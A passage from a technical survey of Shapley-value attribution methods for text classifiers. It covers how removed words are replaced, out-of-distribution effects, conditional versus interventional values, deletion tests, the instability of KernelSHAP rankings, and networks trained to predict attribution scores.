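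In both models the average interaction fell steadily as the two tokens moved apart. It also fell as the pair moved away from the word that the model was predicting. This supports locality as a rule of thumb. In BERT, however, grammar mattered as well. Among pairs at the same distance, those with a closer grammatical connection interacted more, and the effect was strongest for pairs that were far apart. "Nobody" and "good" in the earlier sentence are seven positions apart but only two grammatical links, through "call". A small average over distant pairs is therefore compatible with large interactions in the few pairs that an explanation most needs to get right. (GrammarSHAP, one of the methods that Mosca and colleagues review, takes its groups from the sentence's grammar, though it too works with phrases.)

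In *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2022) directly tested what is lost by grouping only adjacent words. Their method starts from single words and repeatedly merges the two clusters that interact most, wherever they are in the text. In one example, BERT had to judge whether a sentence saying that a buffet is "available" implies another saying that a place "has a" buffet. Its answer depended on combining these two expressions, which a tree of contiguous phrases cannot join until it has merged nearly everything between them.

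On BERT, masking or deleting the top 10% or 20% of words ranked by Ju and colleagues' method lowered the probability of the predicted class by 62.8 points on average, compared with 54.7 for HEDGE, 53.5 for L-Shapley and 52.5 for leave-one-out. A more telling result is that the method also did better than a version that could merge only neighbouring clusters, on both tasks and at every share of masked words. Merging clusters at random brought little or no gain, so the advantage doesn't come simply from having more groups to choose from. The method has to search all pairs of words, which takes around n² attribution scores for a text of n words. Ju and colleagues kept this manageable by using simple scores to find the clusters, because a sampling estimator would have to run again for every pair.

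## Choosing what stands in for a removed word (2018–2026)

Every method described so far, from leave-one-out to phrase trees, runs the model on texts with some words missing. Different ways of filling the gaps define different games. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) list several Shapley values that researchers had defined for the same prediction. These can give very different scores, so Sundararajan and Najmi consider the uniqueness theorem meaningless as a defence of any one of them.

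### Five ways to fill a gap

| Stand-in for the word | Question the scores answer | Model calls per coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the text closes up) | What does the model return for the shorter text? | 1 |
| Padding token or zero vector | What does it return with an empty slot here? | 1 |
| Mask token | What does it return with an unknown word here? | 1 |
| Words drawn from data | What does it return on average with an arbitrary word here? | one per draw |
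| Words proposed by a language model | What does it return on average with another word that fits here? | one per draw, plus calls to the language model |

The first three need the fewest calls, but the classifier may react to the stand-in itself. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (Kim, Yi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "It's also, clearly, great fun.", for which a sentiment model returns a probability of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers the probability to 0.890. This is a drop of 2.5 bits on the paper's log-odds scale, so the comma seems to matter a great deal. Replacing the same comma with the word "a" causes a drop of only 0.13 bits.

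Deleting words can mislead in a similar way, because the attributions may measure the model's reaction to bad grammar. Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, imagine a classifier that treats ungrammatical text as negative. Deleting almost any word from "It's a masterpiece" would lower its score sharply, while deleting words from a negative review would change little.

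Both papers propose substitutes from a language model instead. In Kim and colleagues' method, input marginalization, BERT estimates how likely each word w is to fill the gap, and these probabilities weight the classifier's outputs f:

$$v(N\setminus\{i\})=\sum_{w}p(w\mid\text{other words})\,f(\text{text with } w \text{ in place of word } i)$$

BERT's vocabulary has 30,522 tokens. Skipping those with a probability below 10⁻⁵ leaves an average of 791 calls per word, and the resulting scores have a correlation of 0.9999 with those from the full sum. Raising the threshold to 10⁻³ reduces the average to 33 calls and the correlation to 0.993. At 791 calls per word, leave-one-out scores for a twenty-word sentence would take about 15,800 calls instead of 21.

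Computing Shapley values also requires coalitions with many gaps. Two gaps with 791 candidates each have about 626,000 possible fillings, so a program would have to sample them, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko sampled feature values. Using one random filling per coalition requires no extra classifier calls for that coalition, but it adds noise, which takes more samples to average out.

Harbecke and Alt draw 100 substitutes per word from BERT. One of the reviews they test is the negative "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending". The classifier still classified it as negative when "cold" replaced "forced", but predicted positive with near certainty when the substitute was "warm" or "wonderful". Their method therefore gave "forced" a high score. None of the other methods they compared, including deletion, did so.

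Across whole test sets, the correlation between their scores and deletion scores was 0.60 for an inference task and 0.52 for film reviews. It was only 0.25 for judging whether sentences are grammatical, which is unsurprising because deleting a word can itself make a sentence ungrammatical. These correlations measure how much the choice of replacement affects the scores, not which scores describe the model better.

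Substitution also changes what a score means, because the score now compares a word with its likely alternatives. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, "bit" counts against the negative label because it softens "disappointing". A likely alternative such as "very" would make the text more negative. Replacing "bit" with zeros did not show this effect.

The scores now depend on the language model as well as the classifier. When Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews, the score of "movie" in one sentence fell from 0.631 to 0.321, and that of "film" fell from 0.256 to 0.007. If a language model gives the original word a probability of 1, the replacement is always that same word, and its leave-one-out score is zero however much the classifier relies on it.

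Replacement words drawn without regard to context avoid this dependence but produce unnatural text. Kim and colleagues tried drawing tokens with equal probability and drawing them according to their frequency in the training data. They judged the explanations from equal-probability sampling a failure and those from frequency-based sampling still misleading.

### Two exact answers for one word

In "not good film", the players are "not" and "good", while "film" stays in place because it makes no difference. The first column below gives the scores for the game described at the beginning, where the gaps left by removed words are closed up. The second gives the scores if a language model fills the gaps and the program averages over every possible filling.

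| Players present | v, gaps closed up | v, gaps filled |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.3 |
| not | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| good | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| not, good | −0.6 | −0.6 |

With "good" missing, the average is slightly positive because some fillings give "not bad film". With "not" missing, the average is lower than for "good film" alone because some fillings negate "good".

The Shapley value of "good" is still 0.2 when the gaps are closed up. When the gaps are filled, "good" adds 0.2 if it enters first and −0.7 if it enters second, so its value is −0.25. The value for "not" changes from −0.8 to −0.65.

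All four numbers are exact. More samples would bring an estimate closer to 0.2 or to −0.25, depending on the replacement, but could not determine whether "good" should have a positive or negative value. The totals also differ, at −0.6 and −0.9, because one game compares the text with "film" alone and the other with an average phrase about a film.

### Texts the model never saw in training

The Shapley value gives every coalition size the same total weight, so a word is added to a text that is missing, on average, half of its other words. Most classifiers were never trained on such text. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) argue that, for a given trained model, the output changes because the words were replaced. They therefore reject the common argument that nobody can tell whether the change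 came from missing information or from the strangeness of the input.

Their own argument is that people expect a score to reflect what the model learned from its data. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary, then explains its predictions by replacing each word with a mask token. Each score compares the model's output for the word with its output for a lone mask token, an input that never occurred in training. The output for the mask token depends largely on the model's initial weights and the random seed, so the scores do too.

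The model's developer can exploit this weakness. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes how Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate on real cases but behave differently on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP creates. The resulting explanations made the models look fair.

Hase and colleagues tested which replacements disturb a model least by removing 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measuring the loss of accuracy. They used BERT and RoBERTa on film reviews and an inference task, with ten random seeds. The best replacements were the mask token and an attention mask, which stops the network from attending to the removed positions. Zero vectors were up to 10.5 points worse than the mask token, and closing the gaps was up to 4.7 points worse than the attention mask. Substitutes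 from a language model were regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

This casts doubt on Kim and colleagues' decision to leave the mask token out of their comparison because classifiers never see it in training. However, accuracy only indirectly measures how strange a text is to the classifier. A language model that fills in 80% of a review may well write a fluent review with the opposite opinion, and a classifier that judged the new text correctly would still be marked wrong. Harbecke and Alt had warned that if their method were combined with SHAP, the language model's errors could grow as more words were missing.

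Hase and colleagues address this problem by also training the classifier on a copy of each example that has the same label but keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets, but it raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between replacements.

The method suits people who train their own classifiers. It cannot explain an existing commercial system, because the retrained classifier is a different model. It also trains the classifier to predict labels for reviews whose decisive words may be missing, which may change what the classifier relies on in complete reviews.

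### Averages that credit ignored words

Another reply is to keep the classifier and make the inputs realistic. A *conditional* value function averages the output over complete texts that contain the words in S, in proportion to how likely they are. An *interventional* value function keeps the words in S and fills the other positions without regard to them:

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

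Here X is a random text from the data, x is the text to explain, and S̄ is the set of missing positions. Input marginalization approximates the conditional version with a language model. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional version in 2017, but KernelSHAP approximates it with the interventional version.

The conditional version can credit a word that the model doesn't use. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, prove this with two features that always have the same value and a model that uses only the first. As a text example, suppose half of all texts contain "Los Angeles" and the rest contain neither word. A classifier returns 1 if the text contains "Angeles" and 0 otherwise.

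With no words given, the average output is 1/2. Under the conditional version, "Los" raises it to 1, because "Angeles" always follows. "Angeles" alone also raises it to 1, so each word gets a Shapley value of 1/4. Under the interventional version, the position after "Los" contains "Angeles" only half the time, so the average stays at 1/2 when "Los" is given, and "Los" gets 0 while "Angeles" gets 1/2.

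The conditional result does not violate the dummy axiom, because "Los" changes v. Sundararajan and Najmi explain that the axioms apply to the value function, while people want to know about the model f. They found the same effect in a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of ten features. Conditional Shapley values also credited the seven it did not use.

Estimating conditional averages is also difficult. Few texts in a dataset share even a handful of words in the same positions, so as more words have to match, the original text is soon the only one left to average over. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every feature value of an input is unique in the data, all its features get equal scores, whatever the model does.

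Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version was already correct. A program's inputs cause its output, they reason, regardless of the causal relationships in the outside world. To find the effect of some inputs, one should therefore set them and leave the distribution of the others unchanged. They consider it a mistake to try to improve KernelSHAP with better conditional averages.

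This argument is convincing for someone who wants to know which words the program uses. Kumar and colleagues note that an auditor may prefer the conditional version to learn whether a harmless-looking word carries information about a sensitive one. They call the choice a catch-22 because the interventional version relies on unrealistic inputs, while the conditional version needs a second model of how the features are related.

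Conditional scores also depend on how many players share the same information. If "Los Angeles" is split from one player into two, the weight on a third word's contribution to the empty coalition falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The third word's score can therefore change even though the classifier and the text stay the same.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third approach, which uses a causal diagram to also credit a feature for the effects it has through other features. Such a diagram is rarely available for the words in a sentence.

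### What the axioms leave open

Kumar and colleagues object more generally that the axioms define how to divide a total, while people want explanations for other purposes, such as deciding what to change or detecting bias. The Shapley value is unique only if one requires all the axioms, because other attributions satisfy any two of the three that Kumar and colleagues list. They advise against Shapley-based explanations except in narrow settings where the scores have a clear interpretation.

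*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that exact Shapley values can be zero for a feature that is relevant to the prediction and non-zero for an irrelevant one. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) attributes this to coalitions that should not count in an explanation and calls the whole approach fundamentally flawed. That conclusion is too strong, because a Shapley value of zero is a correct average of contributions that cancel out, as could happen with "good", and it misleads only readers who take it to mean that the word has no effect.

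In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) quote clinical trial researchers who took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the result. Their theorem covers every method that is *complete* (another name for efficiency) and *linear* (in a model without interactions, each feature gets the score it would have alone). Scores from these methods cannot guarantee better answers than random guessing to questions about how the output changes near a given input.

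In a model with one feature and one baseline value, completeness requires the feature's score to equal the output at its actual value minus the output at the baseline. The score depends only on these two endpoints, so with a score of 0.5, the output near the actual value could be rising, flat or falling.

The theorem has three main conditions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its actual value. Bilodeau and colleagues say that a similar proof would work for discrete features with more than a few values.
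- The baseline includes values outside the range in question.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour with many different behaviours elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size can.

Because a word has only two states, present or removed, the theorem does not cover what happens when the word disappears. The theorem more closely addresses what would happen if the writer chose one of thousands of other words.

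It is also a worst-case result, because a user has to be right about every model in the class. Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight standard datasets, which contain tables and images but no text. They advise deciding on the question first and then querying the model directly, many times if necessary. If the question is how removing a single word affects the output, the direct query is leave-one-out.

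### A defence from finance

Chen and Guo (2026), in *Shapley in Context*, defend *baseline* Shapley values, which use one fixed replacement text. They formulate six requirements based on what financial analysts expect and prove that baseline Shapley values meet all six. For example, a word that scores at least as high as its replacement in every context must not get a negative attribution, and a more positive word must not get a lower attribution than a weaker one.

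In one example, a language model sorts companies by sector. It gives "technology" a probability of 0.24 for "The company is a leading marketplace", 0.82 with "AI" added before "marketplace", 0.05 with "lending" added instead, and 0.56 with "AI lending". Adding "AI" raises the probability by 0.58 without "lending" and by 0.51 with it, so the Shapley value of "AI" is the average, about 0.55. The Shapley value of "lending" is about −0.22. An analyst would expect a positive value for "AI" and a negative one for "lending".

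These requirements do little to address the critics' objections. Leave-one-out with the same replacement text also meets all six, so they are no reason to prefer Shapley values. They do not cover words such as "good", which raise the score in some contexts and lower it in others. They also hold for any replacement text, so they cannot be used to choose one.

Chen and Guo's larger test uses companies' annual reports to American regulators. ChatGPT-5.2 rates the described risks from 0 to 10, and the players are the headings of the risk section. Six headings form only 64 coalitions, so exact Shapley values can be computed for each of 30 runs.

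Silicon Valley Bank's report for 2022, the year before it collapsed, scored 10. Credit risks accounted for 4.04 points, market and liquidity risks for 2.75, and general risks for 0.22. Chen and Guo consider this breakdown sensible, since rising interest rates and a lack of liquidity brought the bank down. But the largest share went to credit risks, and a model released years later may have been trained on text about the collapse.

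For such reports, Chen and Guo consider both an empty text and the previous year's report valid baselines. Comparing with an empty text measures a section's overall contribution to the risk score, while comparing with the previous report measures what has changed. This is a good way to choose a replacement, and it means that the same report has more than one correct set of Shapley values.

### Testing scores by deleting words

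Researchers often use *deletion tests*, like the one Chen, Zheng and Ji ran for HEDGE, to compare explanations without relying on axioms. Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) introduced an early version for text in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*. Their network sorted newsgroup posts into twenty topics with 80% accuracy. They compared a gradient-based score with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs.

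They deleted words by setting their vectors to zero. In posts that the network had classified correctly, they deleted the highest-scoring words first and measured how fast accuracy fell. In misclassified posts, they deleted the lowest-scoring words first and measured how fast it rose. Relevance propagation did better in both tests. In the second test, the gradient-based score did worse than deleting words at random, partly because it is never negative and so can't mark words that count against the correct topic.

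A deletion test must also replace the words it removes, and this favours explanations that use the same replacement. If a test replaces one word with padding, no method can beat leave-one-out with padding, because the output change in the test is the leave-one-out score. In "It's also, clearly, great fun.", a method that picks the second comma scores a drop of 0.089 if the test uses padding but only 0.002 if it inserts "a". For the same reason, a method's success in the tests of L-Shapley and HEDGE may partly reflect its choice of replacement.

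Kim and colleagues tried to avoid unnatural text by replacing up to 20% of the words with samples from BERT. They measured the area under the curve of the predicted probability, where a smaller area means the method found more important words. The area was 0.497 for input marginalization, 0.517 for scores based on a token for unknown words, and 0.528 for scores based on zeros. The inputs are more natural, but the test now replaces words the same way input marginalization does.

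They also compared the scores with human sentiment labels for single words. Neutral words scored 0.053 on average with input marginalization and 0.175 with zeros. This check does not depend on a replacement, but it assumes that the classifier treats neutral words as neutral.

Hase and colleagues instead ran deletion tests on ordinary classifiers and on classifiers they had trained with masked text. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop in the predicted class's probability when the chosen words are removed, so higher is better. *Sufficiency* is the drop when only the chosen words remain, so lower is better. Each explanation method could use about 1,000 passes through the model.

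Training classifiers with masked text lowered the comprehensiveness of word sets found by random search from 55.8 to 31.6 points on a set of yes-or-no questions. On the inference task, LIME had worse sufficiency than three search-based methods for ordinary classifiers, but matched or beat them for those trained with masked text. A deletion test on an ordinary classifier can therefore rank methods partly by how well they exploit its reactions to unfamiliar text.

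Random search tries sets of words and keeps the set that scores best on the test. It beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons, by up to 21.5 points. A method can therefore do well by optimising its test score directly, without estimating the contribution of any single word.

Two other approaches use a different model for the test. ROAR retrains the model on data without the top-scoring features, and EVAL-X trains a separate model for the evaluation. Hase and colleagues point out that ROAR works only for evaluating large collections of explanations, and that results from EVAL-X may not apply to the model that made the prediction.

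## Unstable rankings, and networks trained to predict the values (2021–2023)

Two runs of an accurate estimator on the same text should rank its words in nearly the same order. Yang and colleagues tested whether they do at the budgets people use in practice. They drew 500 texts with balanced labels from Yelp-Polarity, where a classifier labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative, and another 500 from MNLI, where it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They explained a public BERT classifier for each task with Captum's estimators, replaced missing tokens with padding, and ran every setting with five random seeds. The experiments took more than 2,000 hours on one A100 GPU.

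| Estimator | Yelp: rank correlation | Yelp: shared top five | Yelp: seconds per text | MNLI: rank correlation | MNLI: shared top five | MNLI: seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 calls | 0.04 | 0.43 | 1.9 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.3 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 calls | 0.16 | 1.09 | 3.5 | 0.24 | 1.79 | 2.0 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 calls | 0.37 | 2.45 | 33.4 | 0.52 | 3.19 | 20.4 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 calls | 0.63 | 3.73 | 123.3 | 0.76 | 4.08 | 89.5 |
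| Permutation sampling, 25 orders | 0.84 | 3.41 | 183.7 | 0.75 | 3.54 | 128.1 |

Two KernelSHAP runs on the same review, each using 200 model calls, share on average only one of their five highest-scoring tokens. Yang and colleagues consider a rank correlation of 0.40 acceptable, but on Yelp KernelSHAP does not reach that level even with 2,000 calls.

On Yelp, permutation sampling with 25 orders is more stable than KernelSHAP with 8,000 calls when measured by rank correlation, but less stable when measured by agreement on the top five tokens. A likely reason is that permutation sampling gives a token with no effect a score of exactly zero, and adds little noise to the score of a token with little effect. KernelSHAP's errors are spread more evenly across tokens, so they reorder the many unimportant ones, which dominate a correlation over the whole text. *A Reliability Study of Explainable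 AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) found a similar split on tabular data when comparing models retrained with different seeds. Tree ensembles had less stable rankings over all 47 features than a linear model, because many features scored near zero, but they had the most stable top fives.

### What the seconds and the squared errors hide

Captum counts single calls for KernelSHAP but whole orders for permutation sampling, and the running times make the comparison harder still. At the speed of the 8,000-call KernelSHAP runs, 184 seconds on Yelp would be enough for about 11,900 calls, and 128 seconds on MNLI for about 11,500. But 25 orders of a 40-token sentence pair need only 977 calls. Either each call took much longer in permutation sampling, or the program also treated the padding at the end of a text as players. The published times don't settle which. (The paper's introduction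 even attributes the 184 seconds to KernelSHAP.)

If the calls were slow, permutation sampling needed about 1,000 of them on MNLI to become as stable as KernelSHAP with 8,000. KernelSHAP would then be faster on this hardware but more expensive for a customer who pays per call.

Two runs with a low mean squared difference can disagree about which word matters most, not just about the order of words with near-zero scores. Suppose one run on a 150-token review gives 0.9 to a single word and zero to the rest, and a second run gives the 0.9 to a different word. The mean squared difference is 2 × 0.81/150, or about 0.01. Yang and colleagues report the same figure for their two most stable settings on Yelp.

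For KernelSHAP, the squared difference rises from the 0.00 already mentioned at 25 calls to 0.82 at 200. With far fewer calls than tokens, the regression probably spreads the total thinly over all tokens, and two sets of tiny scores can't differ by much. At 200 calls, there are about as many equations as unknowns for a long review, and such a regression can turn small irregularities into large scores of opposite sign. (Yang and colleagues put the correlation between squared difference and rank stability on Yelp at −0.41 and call it not significant, although they give p < 0.05, which normally means that it is.)

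### Longer texts, less agreement

On both datasets, the runs agreed less as the texts grew longer, and the decline was already clear at 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues attribute this to words and phrases that can change the label on their own. An accurate estimate has to sample all of them, and a longer text contains many more phrases, so each is sampled less often.

Rankings may also be less stable in longer texts because more tokens share the total score. A text's scores add up to the change in the classifier's output, which can't exceed 1 for a probability. With more tokens, the scores tend to lie closer together, so less noise is enough to swap two of them. Telling two tokens apart also takes more draws, because a coalition helps directly only if it contains exactly one of them. This is true of 28% of KernelSHAP's draws in a text of 20 tokens but only 18% in a text of 150.

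### Stability by removing the randomness

Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping Up SHAP*, trace KernelSHAP's instability to its random choice of coalitions and remove most of that randomness. Like the SHAP library, their version starts with all coalitions that have one feature present or one missing, then all those with two present or two missing, and so on. But it samples at random only within the first group too large for the remaining budget. With 15 features, a budget of 240 or 1,150 coalitions covers complete groups with none left over, so every run gives the same scores.

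For a 150-token review, the first group has 300 coalitions and the second has 22,350, so in practice only the first is small enough to evaluate in full. The scores are then the same on every run, but they are guaranteed to be exact only when no interaction involves more than two words.

Most of the later work on stability uses tabular data. *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) ran two Shapley estimators 50 times per input and tested whether the top feature's lead was larger than sampling noise could explain. For more than a quarter of the inputs, the test could not confirm the top feature at the 5% significance level.

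Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, give the example of a refused loan application for which two runs produced three main reasons each, with none in common. They also find that a distance based on squared differences understates such changes, and that explanations vary even when the model is confident. However, they mainly varied the sample of background data used to fill in missing features, so their runs were estimating the values of slightly different games. Text explanations that use a single padding token don't have this source of variation, so the low correlations on Yelp and MNLI are due more purely to too few model calls.

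### Training a network to give the answer

All the estimators so far compute the scores for each new text from scratch, even though "delicious" probably affects a restaurant-review classifier in much the same way across thousands of reviews. *Amortization* uses this regularity. A second neural network learns from many inputs how the classifier responds, then predicts the scores for a new input in a single pass. This shifts computation from each explanation to the training of the second network.

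Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, train such a network without any precomputed Shapley values. They use the regression from KernelSHAP as the training loss:

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{x}\,\mathbb E_{S}\Bigl[\bigl(v_x(S)-v_x(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\varphi_i(x;\theta)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here x is an input, θ stands for the network's weights, and S is a coalition drawn with KernelSHAP's probabilities. (The full loss also averages over the classes.) Each training step has four parts:

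1. Draw an input and a coalition, and run the model on that coalition.
2. Let the network predict a score for every feature.
3. Add the same amount to all the scores so that they sum to v(N) − v(∅).
4. Adjust the weights to reduce the squared difference between the model's output and the sum of the scores in the coalition.

Suppose the network predicts −0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 for "not", "good" and "film". These add up to 0 instead of −0.6, so part 3 subtracts 0.2 from each, giving −0.7, 0.2 and −0.1. This correction never moves the scores further from the exact values, which here are −0.8, 0.2 and 0. For the coalition {good}, the network's corrected score of 0.2 differs from the actual output of 0.8 by 0.6, and so does the exact Shapley value. But the exact values have the smallest average error over all the draws, so with enough data and a flexible enough network, the best possible weights give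 exact Shapley values.

On three tabular datasets with 12 to 96 features, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 calls per input to match the accuracy of one pass through the trained network. On one image dataset, training took 694 minutes. The network then explained 1,000 images in under three seconds, while KernelSHAP took 454 minutes. Including training, the network therefore takes less total time than KernelSHAP after about 1,500 images. Jethani and colleagues did not test FastSHAP on text.

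### A BERT that predicts another BERT's scores

Yang and colleagues applied amortization to text with a simpler method. They computed reference scores by permutation sampling with 25 orders, then trained a BERT model to reproduce them. A linear layer turns the model's internal vector for each token into one number, and training minimises the squared difference between that number and the token's reference score.

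The 9,815 sets of reference scores for MNLI came from *Thermostat* (Feldhus, Schwarzenberg and Möller, 2021), a public collection compiled so that others would not have to repeat the computation. It holds more than 200,000 explanations of text classifiers from several attribution methods, including permutation sampling, leave-one-out and LIME, and took over 10,000 GPU hours to produce. For Yelp, Yang and colleagues computed 25,000 sets of scores themselves and found that about 5,000 were enough for good results.

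The trained network explains a text in under 50 milliseconds. The next table gives the rank correlation of each method's scores with the 25-order reference.

| Method | Yelp | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 calls | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 calls | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 calls | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| FastSHAP, adapted to text | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Trained network | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Two orders | 0.52 | 0.41 |
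| Three orders | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Five orders | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Network plus two orders | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Network plus three orders | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Network plus five orders | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 25 orders, different seed | 0.84 | 0.75 |

The network is much more accurate than KernelSHAP with 200 calls, but only about as accurate as three sampled orders on Yelp and two on MNLI. Whether training it saves computation depends on how many texts there are to explain. At 184 seconds each, reference scores for 5,000 reviews take about 255 hours, enough time to explain some 42,000 reviews with three orders each. Training the network saves no computation for fewer reviews than that, though an application that has to answer immediately may need it anyway. The same calculation applies to each new classifier, because the network has learned the behaviour of only one.

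### How far to trust the comparison

The reference is an estimate, and two versions of it correlate at only 0.84 on Yelp and 0.75 on MNLI. By the usual correction for a noisy measurement, even the exact values would correlate with the reference at only about 0.92 and 0.87, the square roots of those figures. The same correction puts the network's correlation with the exact values nearer to 0.67 on Yelp and 0.49 on MNLI.

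The reference seems sound apart from this noise. If two estimators make independent errors around the same values, the correlation between them should be close to the geometric mean of each one's correlation with itself across seeds. For KernelSHAP with 8,000 calls on Yelp, this predicts √(0.63 × 0.84) = 0.73, and the measured value is 0.70. On MNLI, the predicted value is 0.75 and the measured value is 0.74. KernelSHAP and permutation sampling therefore appear to be approaching the same ranking.

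Yang and colleagues report that the network's mean squared error against the reference on Yelp is 0.0000045, which can't be right as it stands. Two runs of the reference method differ by 0.0066, so about half of that, 0.0033, is noise in any single run, which no method could predict. An error more than 700 times smaller than this noise suggests that the scores were on a different scale. The problem does not affect rank correlation, which Yang and colleagues recommend as the main measure.

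FastSHAP's poor result is weak evidence against the method. Yang and colleagues had to fit two language models into the GPU's memory, so they could train on only one text at a time, with 32 coalitions per text. Training was unstable and took three days. They blame the 32 coalitions, because they think the network learns to imitate KernelSHAP with 32 calls. But FastSHAP worked well in Jethani and colleagues' tabular experiments with only 32 to 64 coalitions per input, because the noise averages out over many inputs. Training on one text at a time is a more likely cause.

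The trained network always gives the same explanation for the same text, but its training is random. Two networks trained on the same Yelp data with different seeds produced rankings with a correlation of 0.76, lower than the 0.84 between two runs with 25 orders. With a tenth of the training data, the correlation was 0.40. The classifier's training can also change the explanations. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) reports that explanations of equivalent fine-tuned models were almost identical on a simple task, and slightly less stable when the words of the training texts had been shuffled.

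### Adding a few orders, and changing the domain

A network that predicts scores from typical patterns may underestimate the importance of a rare word in a particular text. Yang and colleagues therefore propose *local adaption*, which combines the network's prediction with a few sampled orders of that text. As the table shows, the network plus three orders does as well as five orders alone on Yelp, and the network plus two does as well as three alone on MNLI. With five orders, adding the network's prediction raises the correlation by only 0.02.

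The published algorithm adds the network's scores to the contributions from m orders, then divides the sum of these m + 1 terms by m instead of m + 1. With two orders, this makes every score 50% too large. The rank correlations are still valid because the error multiplies all the scores of a text by the same factor, but the scores no longer add up to the classifier's output. The same division appears in *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026), a doctoral dissertation that reprints the study.

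The algorithm also gives the network's prediction the weight of a single order. On Yelp, where the prediction is about as good as an estimate from three orders, a larger weight would probably have worked better.

Yang and colleagues next trained a classifier and a network to explain it on Yelp, then applied both to film reviews from SST-2. The explaining network's scores had a correlation of about 0.50 with a 25-order reference and took 0.017 seconds per text. KernelSHAP reached 0.46 in 1.6 seconds with 100 calls, and did slightly better than the network with 200. Yang and colleagues advise against relying on such out-of-domain explanations without checking them.

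A deletion test measured how much accuracy fell when the top 1% to 20% of tokens were masked. Masking the network's top tokens lowered accuracy more than masking those chosen by KernelSHAP with 200 calls, but less than masking those chosen with 2,000 calls, even on Yelp, where the network's ranking had been closer to the reference. Correlation over all tokens is therefore a poor guide to how well a method finds the most important ones.

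A last test used the explanations to adapt an MNLI classifier to a different task, judging whether two sentences are paraphrases. Accuracy was 68.0% with the network's scores, 67.4% with KernelSHAP scores from 2,000 calls, and 67.3% with the same score for every token. Identical scores give no information about which tokens matter, so these small differences are weak evidence that the explanations helped.

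### Cheap, noisy training data

Yang and colleagues spent most of their computation making the reference scores reliable. Covert, Kim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Stochastic Amortization* that this is unnecessary. If the training scores are unbiased, a network's expected squared error against them equals its squared error against the exact values plus a constant for the noise. The constant doesn't depend on the network's weights, so the same weights minimise both errors. Noise still slows training, and if the scores are biased, the network learns the wrong values.

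Covert and colleagues tested this on images cut into 196 patches. They trained a network on KernelSHAP scores from as few as 512 calls per image, and its predictions were much more accurate than the scores it learned from. Its error was similar to KernelSHAP's with 10,000 to 40,000 calls, though the training scores used about a tenth as many. With equal computation, including training, the network was more accurate than estimating each image's scores separately, for every dataset size they tried from 250 to 10,000 images. It was about as accurate as FastSHAP. Training on scores from a biased estimator gave poor results, as the theory predicts.

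If this carries over to text, sampling 25 orders for each of 5,000 reviews was an inefficient use of computation. An estimate from a single order is also unbiased, so sampling one order for each of 125,000 reviews would take the same number of calls and train the network on 25 times as many texts. Covert and colleagues tested only images and tabular data, and they leave open how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between adding examples and making the estimates for each example more accurate.

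## Scoring interactions between words directly (2020–2026)

A single score per word doesn't show how words interact, so *interaction indices* also score pairs of words, and sometimes larger groups. HEDGE split texts based on such scores, whereas the methods below present the scores as the explanation.

For two words i and j and a coalition T that contains neither, the basic quantity is the change in what i adds when j is also present:

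$$\Delta_{ij}v(T)=v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})+v(T)$$

For the redundant pair "superb, wonderful", this is 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0 = −0.9. For the complementary pair "thumbs up", it is 0.9 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +0.9, and for two independent words it is zero. This number distinguishes the three games, whose Shapley values were all 0.45.

In a longer text, the result can depend on T. The *Shapley interaction index* averages it over all coalitions, with the weights that arise if i and j enter a random order together, as one player:

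$$I_{ij}=\sum_{T\not\ni i,j}\frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}v(T)$$

In "not good film", the index for "not" and "good" is −1.2, because the difference is −1.2 with or without "film". A negative index means only that two words add less together than separately. This can happen because one word negates the other, as here, or because they repeat each other, as in "superb, wonderful".

### Three ways to divide a three-word term

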